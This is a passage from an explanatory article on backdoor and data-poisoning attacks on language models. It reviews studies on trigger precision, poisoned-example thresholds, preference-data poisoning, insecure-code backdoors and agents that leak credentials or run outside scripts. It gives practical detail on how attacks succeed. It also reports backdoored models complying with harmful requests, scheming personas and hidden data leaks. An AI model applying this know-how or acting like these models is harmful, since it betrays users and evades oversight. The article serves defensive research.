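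The extra examples may not be the only cause, because Yang and colleagues also changed the training. They started from a finished clean classifier and adjusted only the vectors of the three trigger words. But Clarke and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the extra examples matter, since clean requests containing other names tied their backdoor to "Michael".

The model learns to match keywords exactly only in the respects that the training examples cover. Yang and colleagues inserted the three words at random positions, and the backdoor worked regardless of their order. Four differently worded sentences containing all three words triggered the backdoor between 95.66% and 95.80% of the time.

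Requiring several words also makes accidental activation rarer. Three words that each occur in 1% of inputs would appear together in one input in a million if they were independent, though words like "friends" and "cinema" aren't. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a test of three backdoored models on 5,000 general-purpose requests. With a one-word trigger, the backdoor fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for two words and 0.1% (about five requests) for four or five. The success rate on triggered requests was above 94% for all trigger lengths.

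### Near-trigger accuracy

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure precision by near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a "similar-looking but distinct trigger" that do not set off the backdoor. If 7 of 100 such inputs set it off, the near-trigger accuracy is 93%, and Yang and colleagues' measure for the same wrong trigger would be 7%.

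Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a phrase of three invented Latin words followed them. The training data also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the phrase, each answered with a refusal. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, refused every harmful request without the phrase and complied with 96% of those that had it. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so about one near-miss in fourteen set off the backdoor, which clean accuracy alone would not have revealed.

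The model reached 93% although the refusals it trained on contained no near-misses. This doesn't show that invented phrases are more precise triggers than Yang and colleagues' sentence, because one test used lookalike phrases and the other used fragments of the real trigger. Souly and colleagues' definition also doesn't specify how similar the wrong trigger must be. Near-trigger accuracies can be compared between studies only if the imitations are equally close to the real triggers.

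How precisely a model matches its trigger can also change during training. Souly and colleagues continued the pre-training of Pythia, an open model, on a few batches containing only poisoned text. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, while clean accuracy didn't. When they returned to training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. In runs that mixed clean and poisoned text from the start, near-trigger accuracy stayed high. These results fit the idea that clean examples narrow the trigger, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

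### Names, and a keyword missing from the training data

Names differ from other keywords because an attacker may want ordinary users to use them. Every mention of a targeted politician or company is then a success, and the backdoor fires accidentally only when it responds to a different name. Zhang and colleagues didn't count how often names appear, which would vary greatly with the topic and the news.

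In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test detection methods. They used five types of trigger, two of which involve names.

| Type | What the poisoned training prompts contain | What activates the backdoor in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" | "pls" |
| Several tokens | A statement that the year is 2027 (2026 in clean prompts) | The 2027 statement |
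| Semantic | Various phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" | "Joe Biden", which never appears in training |
| Paraphrase | The whole prompt reworded in Gen-Z slang | New prompts in that slang |
| Entity | Questions concerning Elon Musk, with nothing inserted | New questions concerning him |

The clean prompts for the year trigger are near-misses, since they differ from the poisoned ones by a single digit. The single-token trigger, "Pls", is an everyday abbreviation of "please", so it would often appear by chance in prompts to a deployed model. Hughes and colleagues' rates for clean prompts don't cover these accidental uses, because those prompts lack the token.

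The semantic trigger can work without its keyword because fine-tuning changes how the model responds to internal features as well as to particular words. A pre-trained model has learned to represent "President Biden" and "Joe Biden" in similar ways, since both refer to the same man. When the poisoned examples use many different phrases for him, training ties the response mainly to the feature those phrases share, just as the toy classifier relied on the shared keyword rather than on each review's own rare word. A new phrase that activates this feature can therefore set off the backdoor.

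The absence of "Joe Biden" from the training data is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because both words appear there in other phrases. Other politicians' names are a better test, and in a Llama-3.1-8B model with this backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from Biden to prominent US politicians. The clean examples were mostly the same instructions without any trigger, so they did little to train the model to distinguish between politicians.

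Some of the 97% may be unrelated to politicians. Hughes and colleagues also tried thousands of random tokens on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, and the median token made it comply 53% of the time. Comparing politicians' names with, say, athletes' names in the same model would settle the question.

The entity trigger is even broader. A prompt about Tesla's factories activates it without naming Musk. In the strongest model of each size, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, compared with 0% to 3% of answers to prompts without the trigger. Those low rates are weak evidence of precision, because the untriggered prompts include questions as remote as what wind power is. A question about another car manufacturer would be a harder test.

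### Triggers that are not words

Style, grammar and input length can also serve as triggers. *Hidden Killer* (2021) used sentence structure and reported a success rate of almost 100%, although Shen and colleagues' doubts about success rates for style triggers also apply to syntactic ones. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses length. A language model receives information about each token's position as well as its identity, so fine-tuning can tie a response to inputs over a certain number of tokens, regardless of their content. A chat grows with every message, so it can activate such a trigger without anyone supplying it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a demonstration in which the backdoor succeeded in 75% of trials once the conversation was longer than 700 tokens.

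## How many poisoned examples it takes

In the toy classifier, adding clean reviews did not reduce the effect of ten poisoned reviews on the keyword's weight. Most studies nevertheless describe an attack by its poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training data. The rate would be the right measure if clean examples diluted the effect of poisoned ones. An attacker would then need ten times as many poisoned examples for a dataset ten times as large, and collecting more clean data would be a defence.

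An experiment with a dataset of fixed size can't test this assumption, because doubling the number of poisoned examples also doubles their share. Wan and colleagues gave an early count in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), where they attacked T5, a Google language model. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples made the model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. In 2024 Bowen, Gleave, Pelrine and others tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from a small poisoned share significantly more readily. If larger models also train on more data, it matters a great deal whether the extra data dilutes the poison.

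### A hundredfold more clean data

Souly and colleagues varied the two quantities separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the poisoned requests and the equal number of refusals described earlier, along with ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and mixed in the poisoned ones at random. They trained for one epoch at a constant learning rate, ran each setting five times, and compared the medians.

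The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 of them, the backdoor worked about equally well whether the dataset had 1,000 examples (10% poisoned) or 100,000 (0.1% poisoned). Souly and colleagues found the same in pre-training, where about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried.

They also searched for a formula that fits the Llama results:

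success rate = 0.86 · T^(−0.86^n)

Here T is the total number of training examples and n the number of poisoned ones. The formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

To keep the success rate constant as T grows, an attacker has to keep 0.86^n · ln T constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln T by 5/3, and ln(5/3) divided by 0.151 (the size of ln 0.86) is 3.4. By this formula, the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples when there is a hundred times as much data.

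The table is more reliable on how little T matters than on the exact thresholds. The formula can't exceed 86%, but one of the Llama models complied with 96% of triggered requests. Souly and colleagues also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when the trigger appeared. The similar formula they fitted to those results reaches 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the model needed between 50 and 90 in the experiments. They warn that quite different formulas could fit equally well.

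The German experiment still supports the main result. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, though the researchers could run each setting only one to three times. They also repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, where the attack took more poisoned examples than on Llama. They couldn't explain the difference because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

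*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a similar threshold for a related backdoor. The backdoor started working at around 50 poisoned examples in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. For every poisoned example, the data also contained one refusal of a prompt without the trigger.

### Learning rate and order

The number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor the same model depends on the learning rate. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues changed the multiplier that scales the service's learning rate. Reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16 and 90 at a multiplier of 1. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, presumably because each one then changes the weights less.

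The order of the examples also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned requests and their refusals at the start of Llama's training, the attack mostly failed because the harmless instructions that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples had come first. Putting the poisoned examples at the end of training worked well with 100 or more of them if the learning rate stayed constant. It hardly worked when the learning rate fell towards zero, because the last training steps were too small.

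Twenty poisoned examples could be enough at the start of training but not at the end. This puzzled the researchers, because no clean training came after the examples at the end to erase their effect. They suspect that the earlier clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to a point from which the backdoor was harder to learn. When the dataset had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, less clean training came before the poisoned examples, and the attack needed fewer of them.

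Clean data makes little difference when it is mixed in with the poisoned examples, but training on large amounts of it before or after them weakens the backdoor. An outsider who slips examples into a dataset usually can't control their order, but most trainers shuffle their data, which helps the attacker by mixing the poisoned examples with clean ones.

### Poison that works only when diluted

In one set of experiments, clean data made a backdoor much stronger. Clarke and colleagues used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that the output doesn't visibly express. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists, which contained no German.

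A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered 72.0% of prompts containing "Michael" in German, and none of the prompts with other names or no name. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture still produced 0% German answers, so longer training did not cause the change. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers.

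Another experiment kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and changed only the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. The height of this peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs with newly generated lists gave 36.7% at the same share and peaked when 35% of the lists were poisoned.

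The clean data had to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, the rate was 0%. In a milder version of the experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test that graded it, under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to care only about passing. When the model was trained on 970 of these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. Replacing four fifths of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks raised the rate to 15.7%. The rate was 9.7% when the replacements came from Alpaca and 6.0% when they were maths problems.

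The number of poisoned examples still set a floor. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B, 500 gave 18.0% German answers at the end of training, and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The poisoned share alone predicted little. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4b-it, and these were the highest rates during training:

| Poisoned lists | All lists | Poisoned share | German answers to "Michael" |
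|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30,000 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 10% | 42.7% |
| 2,500 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 92.0% (one run) |

The smallest share had by far the largest effect.

### A regression with two features

The formula quoted earlier from Clarke and colleagues comes from a ridge regression, a kind that penalises large coefficients. Its two features here are the task of continuing a list and the name "Michael". Let u and v be the amounts of German that the language model attributes to the task and to the name. A poisoned example has both features, so fitting it perfectly requires u + v = 1. A clean list has only the task, so fitting it requires u = 0. With n poisoned and m clean lists of the same kind, training minimises:

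n(1 − u − v)² + m·u² + a·u² + c·v²

The last two terms are the penalty. Setting the derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives n(1 − u − v) = (a + m)·u = c·v, so the ratio of u to v is c/(a + m).

With the same illustrative values as before, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and no clean data, the task gets 1,500/50, or 30 times as much credit as the name. The poisoned lists can't correct this, because they always contain both features and fit equally well whichever one gets the credit. In the equation, each clean list has the same effect as a slightly larger penalty on u. With 100,000 clean lists, the name gets about 67 times as much credit as the task.

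The table works this out for 5,000 poisoned lists. A value of 1 would mean that the model fully shows the behaviour.

| Clean lists | Same task, no trigger (u) | Unrelated prompt with trigger (v) | Same task with trigger (u + v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 1,450 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Measurements inside the network fit this account fairly well. Clarke and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to answer in German moves Qwen3-8B's internal state near the end of the network by 736 units on their scale. They then examined a copy trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, which gave no German answers at the end of training. Its internal state had moved 100 units towards German for prompts with "Michael" and 51 for prompts with other names, so the copy had evidently learned a slight shift towards German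 whatever the name. In a copy trained on the diluted poison, the state moved 600 units towards German for prompts with "Michael", and mostly in unrelated directions for prompts with other names.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Souly and colleagues found that clean data makes little difference, while Clarke and colleagues found that it can be decisive. But Souly and colleagues never trained on poison alone. Even their smallest datasets contained a refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example. These requests were not necessarily the ones that appeared with the trigger, but they were of the same kind, so they provided the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The extra data that brought the total to 100,000 consisted of harmless instructions, which resemble the poison much less and so should have little effect under the regression model.

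The German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo is a harder case, because its clean data did resemble the poison. All the examples were questions from the same pool. The poisoned ones had the trigger and a German answer, and the clean ones had an English answer. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold did not lower the threshold. The two groups of researchers tested the backdoor differently, however. Souly and colleagues used the kind of prompt that they had poisoned. This corresponds to the last column of the table, where 100,000 clean examples change the result only from 0.99 to 0.77. Clarke and colleagues used unrelated prompts, which correspond to the column that rises from 0.03 to 0.76. Their image classifier, described earlier, showed the same split.

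The poison also differed in strength. Souly and colleagues' poisoned answers openly showed the target behaviour, while the number lists carried only a faint trace of it. Clarke and colleagues also tested poison that showed the behaviour openly, in the form of risky financial advice. Without a trigger, 1,500 such examples made Qwen3-8B give misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of unrelated questions. Adding 30,000 general instructions diluted the poison, as expected under the older assumption, and the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. When the 1,500 examples had a system prompt as their trigger, the model trained with the same 30,000 instructions still gave misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time with that prompt, and 3% to 5% of the time without it.

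That system prompt instructed the model to be malicious, so it may have caused some of the behaviour itself. But 6,000 examples with a meaningless tag as the trigger still produced rates of 39% to 44%. The poison didn't need clean data to take effect in either case. The clean data mainly removed the behaviour from prompts without the trigger.

The two studies are therefore compatible, though nobody has tested this by training Souly and colleagues' Llama model on the poisoned requests without the refusals. The regression model predicts that the Llama model would still comply with harmful requests containing the trigger, and would also start to comply without it.

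### An agent that needed about a thousand

A third study, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), did include datasets with more poisoned examples than clean ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was the year in the system prompt, and the target behaviour was to add a malicious command to the one the user had asked for. They did 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as learned if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

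No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations passed that mark, even where they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their clean data varied only fourfold, so their evidence is weaker than that of Souly and colleagues, which covered a hundredfold range. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final losses were almost identical.

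The share of poisoned conversations did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When at least half of the conversations were clean, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor ran the malicious command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When most were poisoned, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The regression model also predicts this, because with too few clean examples it attributes part of the trigger's effect to the task.

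Thresholds of about 50 and about 1,000 are hard to compare because the studies repeated their poisoned examples a different number of times. Souly and colleagues' models were trained on each example once, Pallakonda and colleagues' twice, and most of Clarke and colleagues' ten times. Clarke and colleagues found that 50,000 different poisoned lists used once (84.0% German answers) worked about as well as 5,000 used ten times (72.0%), which suggests that total exposures are a better measure than the number of different examples. The gap between the studies is wider by that measure, with about 50 exposures for the German answers of GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,500 for the agent and 5,000 for the number lists. A single changed year is a much subtler trigger than three invented Latin words, and an extra command may be harder to learn than a change of language, but no experiment has separated the effects of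 the trigger and the behavior.

### What a poison rate tells a defender

A poisoning rate is of little use for predicting whether a backdoor will work unless the size of the dataset is also known. Suppose a company caps each outside contributor at 0.1% of its fine-tuning data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, that allows one poisoned example, which is harmless on all the evidence above. In a dataset of 100,000, it allows 100, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor in Llama. Limiting the number of examples per contributor would make more sense, although no single number is safe for every trigger, behaviour and learning rate.

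The poisoning rate determines how hard the poison is to find. Someone who reads randomly chosen examples from a dataset that is 10% poisoned needs about 30 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. At 0.1%, they need about 3,000, and they still have to recognise the poisoned example when they see it. Adding clean data therefore makes the same poisoned examples harder to find without making them much less effective.

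A high poisoning rate can even help the defender, because when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones of the same kind, the behaviour tends to appear even without the trigger, so ordinary testing can catch it. But testing a suspicious batch by itself isn't reliable. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 number lists would have passed such a test with 0% German answers, so the trial run has to include the clean data that the batch will be mixed with.

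## What the keyword can switch on

A poisoned classifier can misbehave only by giving the wrong label. That can still be harmful if the classifier checks online comments for abuse, as in some of Yang and colleagues' experiments. An attacker has far more options with a model that writes text. The attacker can make it slant an opinion, comply with requests it would normally refuse or write unsafe code, and an agent can also carry out what it writes. This wider range of behaviours makes it harder to measure whether a backdoor works.

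### Success without a correct label

Successful attacks on a classifier are easy to count, because each test item has one correct label and the attacker wants a different one. A question to a chatbot has many acceptable answers, so the way to count successes depends on what the attacker wants it to say. A program can search replies for a fixed string, such as a particular command. Insults and slanted opinions have no fixed wording, so researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to check replies for them.

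In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, by adding a trigger to the instruction and replacing the answer with an insulting one or a refusal. They fine-tuned four models on the result and tested them on 218 other instructions, using GPT-4o to check the answers for insults and unjustified refusals. For two of the models, the table gives the share of triggered instructions for which GPT-4o found either.

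| Trigger | Model | Insults: clean model | Insults: poisoned model | Refusals: clean model | Refusals: poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | Llama2-7B | 0.0% | 83.5% | 3.2% | 87.6% |
| "cf" | Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 48.6% | 2.8% | 42.2% |
| Sentence structure | Llama2-7B | 0.0% | 96.3% | 33.0% | 87.2% |
| Sentence structure | Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 87.6% | 8.7% | 88.5% |

The clean Llama2-7B "refused" a third of the instructions that had the sentence-structure trigger. The researchers added this trigger by rewriting each instruction in a fixed grammatical pattern, which could remove the question. In their example, a question about a car's average speed becomes a statement with nothing to answer. Subtracting the clean model's refusal rate, as Shen and colleagues recommend, reduces the attack's effect from 87.2 to 54.2 percentage points.

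The rates for "cf" in Qwen3-8B are puzzlingly low. The model was trained on more than 10,000 poisoned examples, whereas 100 were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Evidently, a large number of poisoned examples doesn't guarantee a reliable backdoor.

Judges also make mistakes. If s is the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is:

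measured rate = h·s + f·(1 − s)

Suppose the backdoor works 80% of the time, and the judge correctly counts 90% of successes (h) and wrongly counts 5% of other replies (f). The measured rate is then 73%. A clean model that never misbehaves would score 5%. Subtracting this gives 68%, which is further from the true 80%, because the subtraction removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the successes the judge missed. Dividing 68% by h − f, or 0.85, gives the correct 80%. A researcher can estimate h and f by having people check a sample of the verdicts.

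Clean accuracy also becomes a matter of judgement. GPT-4o judged that the clean Llama2-7B followed 57.8% of untriggered instructions properly and the clean Qwen3-8B 90.4%. All 16 backdoors that Kim and Lee built into these two models lowered these percentages. Thirteen lowered them by about 1 to 16 percentage points, but one cut Llama2-7B's to 16.5%. That backdoor was designed to make the model refuse instructions written in the style GPT-4o uses when it rewrites them. Ordinary instructions may have been close enough to that style to trigger it.

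A backdoored chatbot can also look normal on one test and not on another. A post on the forum LessWrong, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, compares backdoored models with models given the same fine-tuning without poison. Accuracy hardly differed on three common tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it differed by −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer wrongly. The poison had therefore changed more than the response to the trigger, and an owner who ran only the other three tests would have missed this.

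### Slanted opinions and false agreement

A backdoor triggered by a name can make a chatbot answer negatively about that person or product. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) added 52 poisoned examples (0.1% of the data) to Alpaca. The share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Hughes and colleagues' newer backdoors targeting Elon Musk were stronger, with more than half of the answers negative in the best model of each size.

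Neither result is much evidence of whether readers would change their minds. A judge that counts negative answers also treats mild criticism and a smear alike, and an attacker might prefer mild criticism because it looks like an honest opinion. For this kind of target, a backdoor with a lower measured success rate could be more useful to the attacker.

False agreement is easier to score, since scoring it only requires checking whether the answer repeats the user's wrong suggestion. Khilar's capital-city models, built from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, repeated the wrong suggestion almost 100% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger phrase. Without the phrase, they answered about 88% of questions correctly.

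The wrong answer also changes with the user's suggestion, so this backdoor has no fixed output for a detector to look for. Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). However, Khilar's task is artificial, and a large chatbot that has learned to correct users on many subjects might be harder to train this way.

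### Requests the model would refuse

A backdoor that removes refusals lets its owner get any answer the model could give but would normally withhold. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples contained full answers to harmful requests. Tan and colleagues showed in *The 'Sure' Trap* that a single word of agreement can be enough. After fine-tuning on such examples, some models agreed to harmful requests that contained the trigger and then answered them, while a more strictly trained model gave only the word of agreement. Searching the output for agreement would count both as successes, so the researchers had to measure agreement and harmful content separately.

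Their result suggests that the poison doesn't have to teach the model anything harmful. The pre-trained model can already produce the harmful answer, and post-training has taught it to refuse. The backdoor only has to switch off the refusal, which may explain why a few dozen examples can be enough.

### Poisoned preference data

An attacker can also remove refusals by poisoning preference data, which consists of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator who adds a keyword to prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants the keyword to make the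 chatbot comply with any request.

The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the chatbot. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer with the keyword present fell from 75% to 44%. In Llama-2 chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor needed about 5% poisoned data to survive the whole training process. This is probably partly because the reward model can only reward a harmful answer that the chatbot happens to write, and only when the prompt contains the keyword.

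Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model. The loss for a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ is:

loss = − log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the model gave before this training, and β sets how strongly the comparisons count. As in the toy classifier, σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities. To lower the loss, training raises the probability of y₊ relative to y₋. If a poisoned comparison has the keyword in x and a harmful answer as y₊, the chatbot learns directly from that answer, much as it would in supervised fine-tuning.

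DPO should therefore be easier to poison, and *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that it is. The attack needed at least 4% poisoned data with reinforcement learning but only 0.5% with DPO, provided the attacker poisoned the comparisons with the most influence on training. An annotator who doesn't know the rest of the data would have trouble identifying those comparisons. Both studies give thresholds as percentages, and neither shows whether the number of poisoned comparisons matters more than their share, as it does in Souly and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning.

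### Insecure code

A coding assistant can cause harm after the conversation is over, because a developer may copy its suggestion into a product. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes experiments with three unsafe patterns: filling a web-page template with unchecked input, switching off certificate checks in web requests, and opening a network service to every connection on a machine. Researchers at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas planted a small number of poisoned files among more than a million Python files from popular GitHub repositories. Models fine-tuned on this kind of data wrote the unsafe code when the input contained the attacker's cue. When the researchers removed the files their tool had identified, the attack success rate fell almost to zero, which is good evidence that those few files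 had caused the behaviour.

All three patterns are also common in harmless code. For example, a programmer may switch off certificate checks in a test that runs only on their own computer. So a developer who finds the flaw has little reason to suspect that anyone planted it.

Individuals and small companies have built similar backdoors with few resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a February 2025 demonstration of a coding model that inserts backdoors into the programs it writes. Training took 30 minutes on one graphics card and used fewer than 100 examples. BadSeek's maker trained the model to behave as if it had received a different system prompt, and didn't need examples of backdoored code. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how the security company AISLE put a context-dependent code backdoor into five open models. AISLE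 fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Behaviour that spreads beyond the poison

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. About 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were then misaligned, such as praising tyrants or giving dangerous advice.

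In the next experiment, the training answers contained a security flaw when a certain tag came before the request and were secure otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the tag, and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The training data had linked the tag only to insecure code, but the tag also triggered hostile answers on other subjects.

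The rate with the tag was also higher than in the model that had learned to write insecure code unconditionally. Clarke and colleagues later found that clean examples of the same task made a behaviour spread further to unrelated prompts with the trigger. Betley and colleagues' secure answers may have raised the rate in the same way, but the GPT-4o experiment was not designed to test this.

These percentages depend on the judge and the choice of questions. Betley and colleagues had a language model score each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, counted scores below 30 as misaligned, and left out incoherent answers. A different cut-off would change the percentages, but would be very unlikely to remove the gap between less than 0.1% and about half.

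The effect also occurs in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) built backdoored reasoning models that could often describe their own triggers. However, the written reasoning sometimes gave a harmless-sounding justification for a harmful answer, so reading it did not reliably reveal the backdoor.

A trigger can even switch on a persona that is absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. The model had learned about both films in pre-training, and fine-tuning led it to apply that knowledge. Reading every fine-tuning example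 would not have revealed the trigger or the target behaviour.

### Actions by agents

An agent's output can be a tool call, an instruction that surrounding software carries out. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, with LoRA. The fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user typed an everyday phrase about summarising meetings, it proposed a tool call to read a file of credentials. Chaos Labs used dummy credentials. With real ones, the damage would have depended on whether the surrounding software allowed the call.

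Attackers can also poison the data used to train agents. Developers often improve agents by training them on records of earlier agents at work, and ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* warns that this makes it easy to plant a backdoor. In its experiments, poisoning 2% of the records was enough to make agents leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. The agents still completed their assigned tasks, so measuring task completion would not have revealed the leak. Pallakonda and colleagues' command-running agent likewise added a malicious command to the one the user had requested.

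An agent also reads web pages, files and error messages, and any of these can contain the trigger. In a Microsoft demonstration called Lazarus, the trigger was an error message. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes how the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos altered ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent model, and asked it to repair a server program. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server refused a connection, it told the computer to download and run an outside script.

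Lazarus shows what a trigger can make an agent do, but it isn't evidence about poisoned fine-tuning, because Papailiopoulos changed the weights directly, without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that this kind of attacker needs write access to the stored model, for instance through a compromised account. An attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't need that access.

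### Demonstrations and attacks in use

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker harming anyone with a backdoor that a language model learned from poisoned fine-tuning data. Security writing can suggest otherwise because it often mixes demonstrations with real attacks, and learned behaviour with ordinary malicious software.

AISLE writes that model poisoning "has already happened in the wild" and cites PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. Mithril edited an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing and uploaded it to a public site under a name resembling the real developer's. PoisonGPT showed that people could mistake an altered model for the original, but it involved no criminal attacker and no poisoned fine-tuning data.

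Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. This code is stored in the model files and can run when somebody loads them. It is separate from anything the model learned, and it doesn't need a keyword to run.

Microsoft published two easily confused pieces of research in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The other, Lazarus, covers edited neurons, and Microsoft's statement that it has seen no attacker using the technique applies only to Lazarus. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of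 information security at Exabeam, accepts that organisations should prepare but says that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

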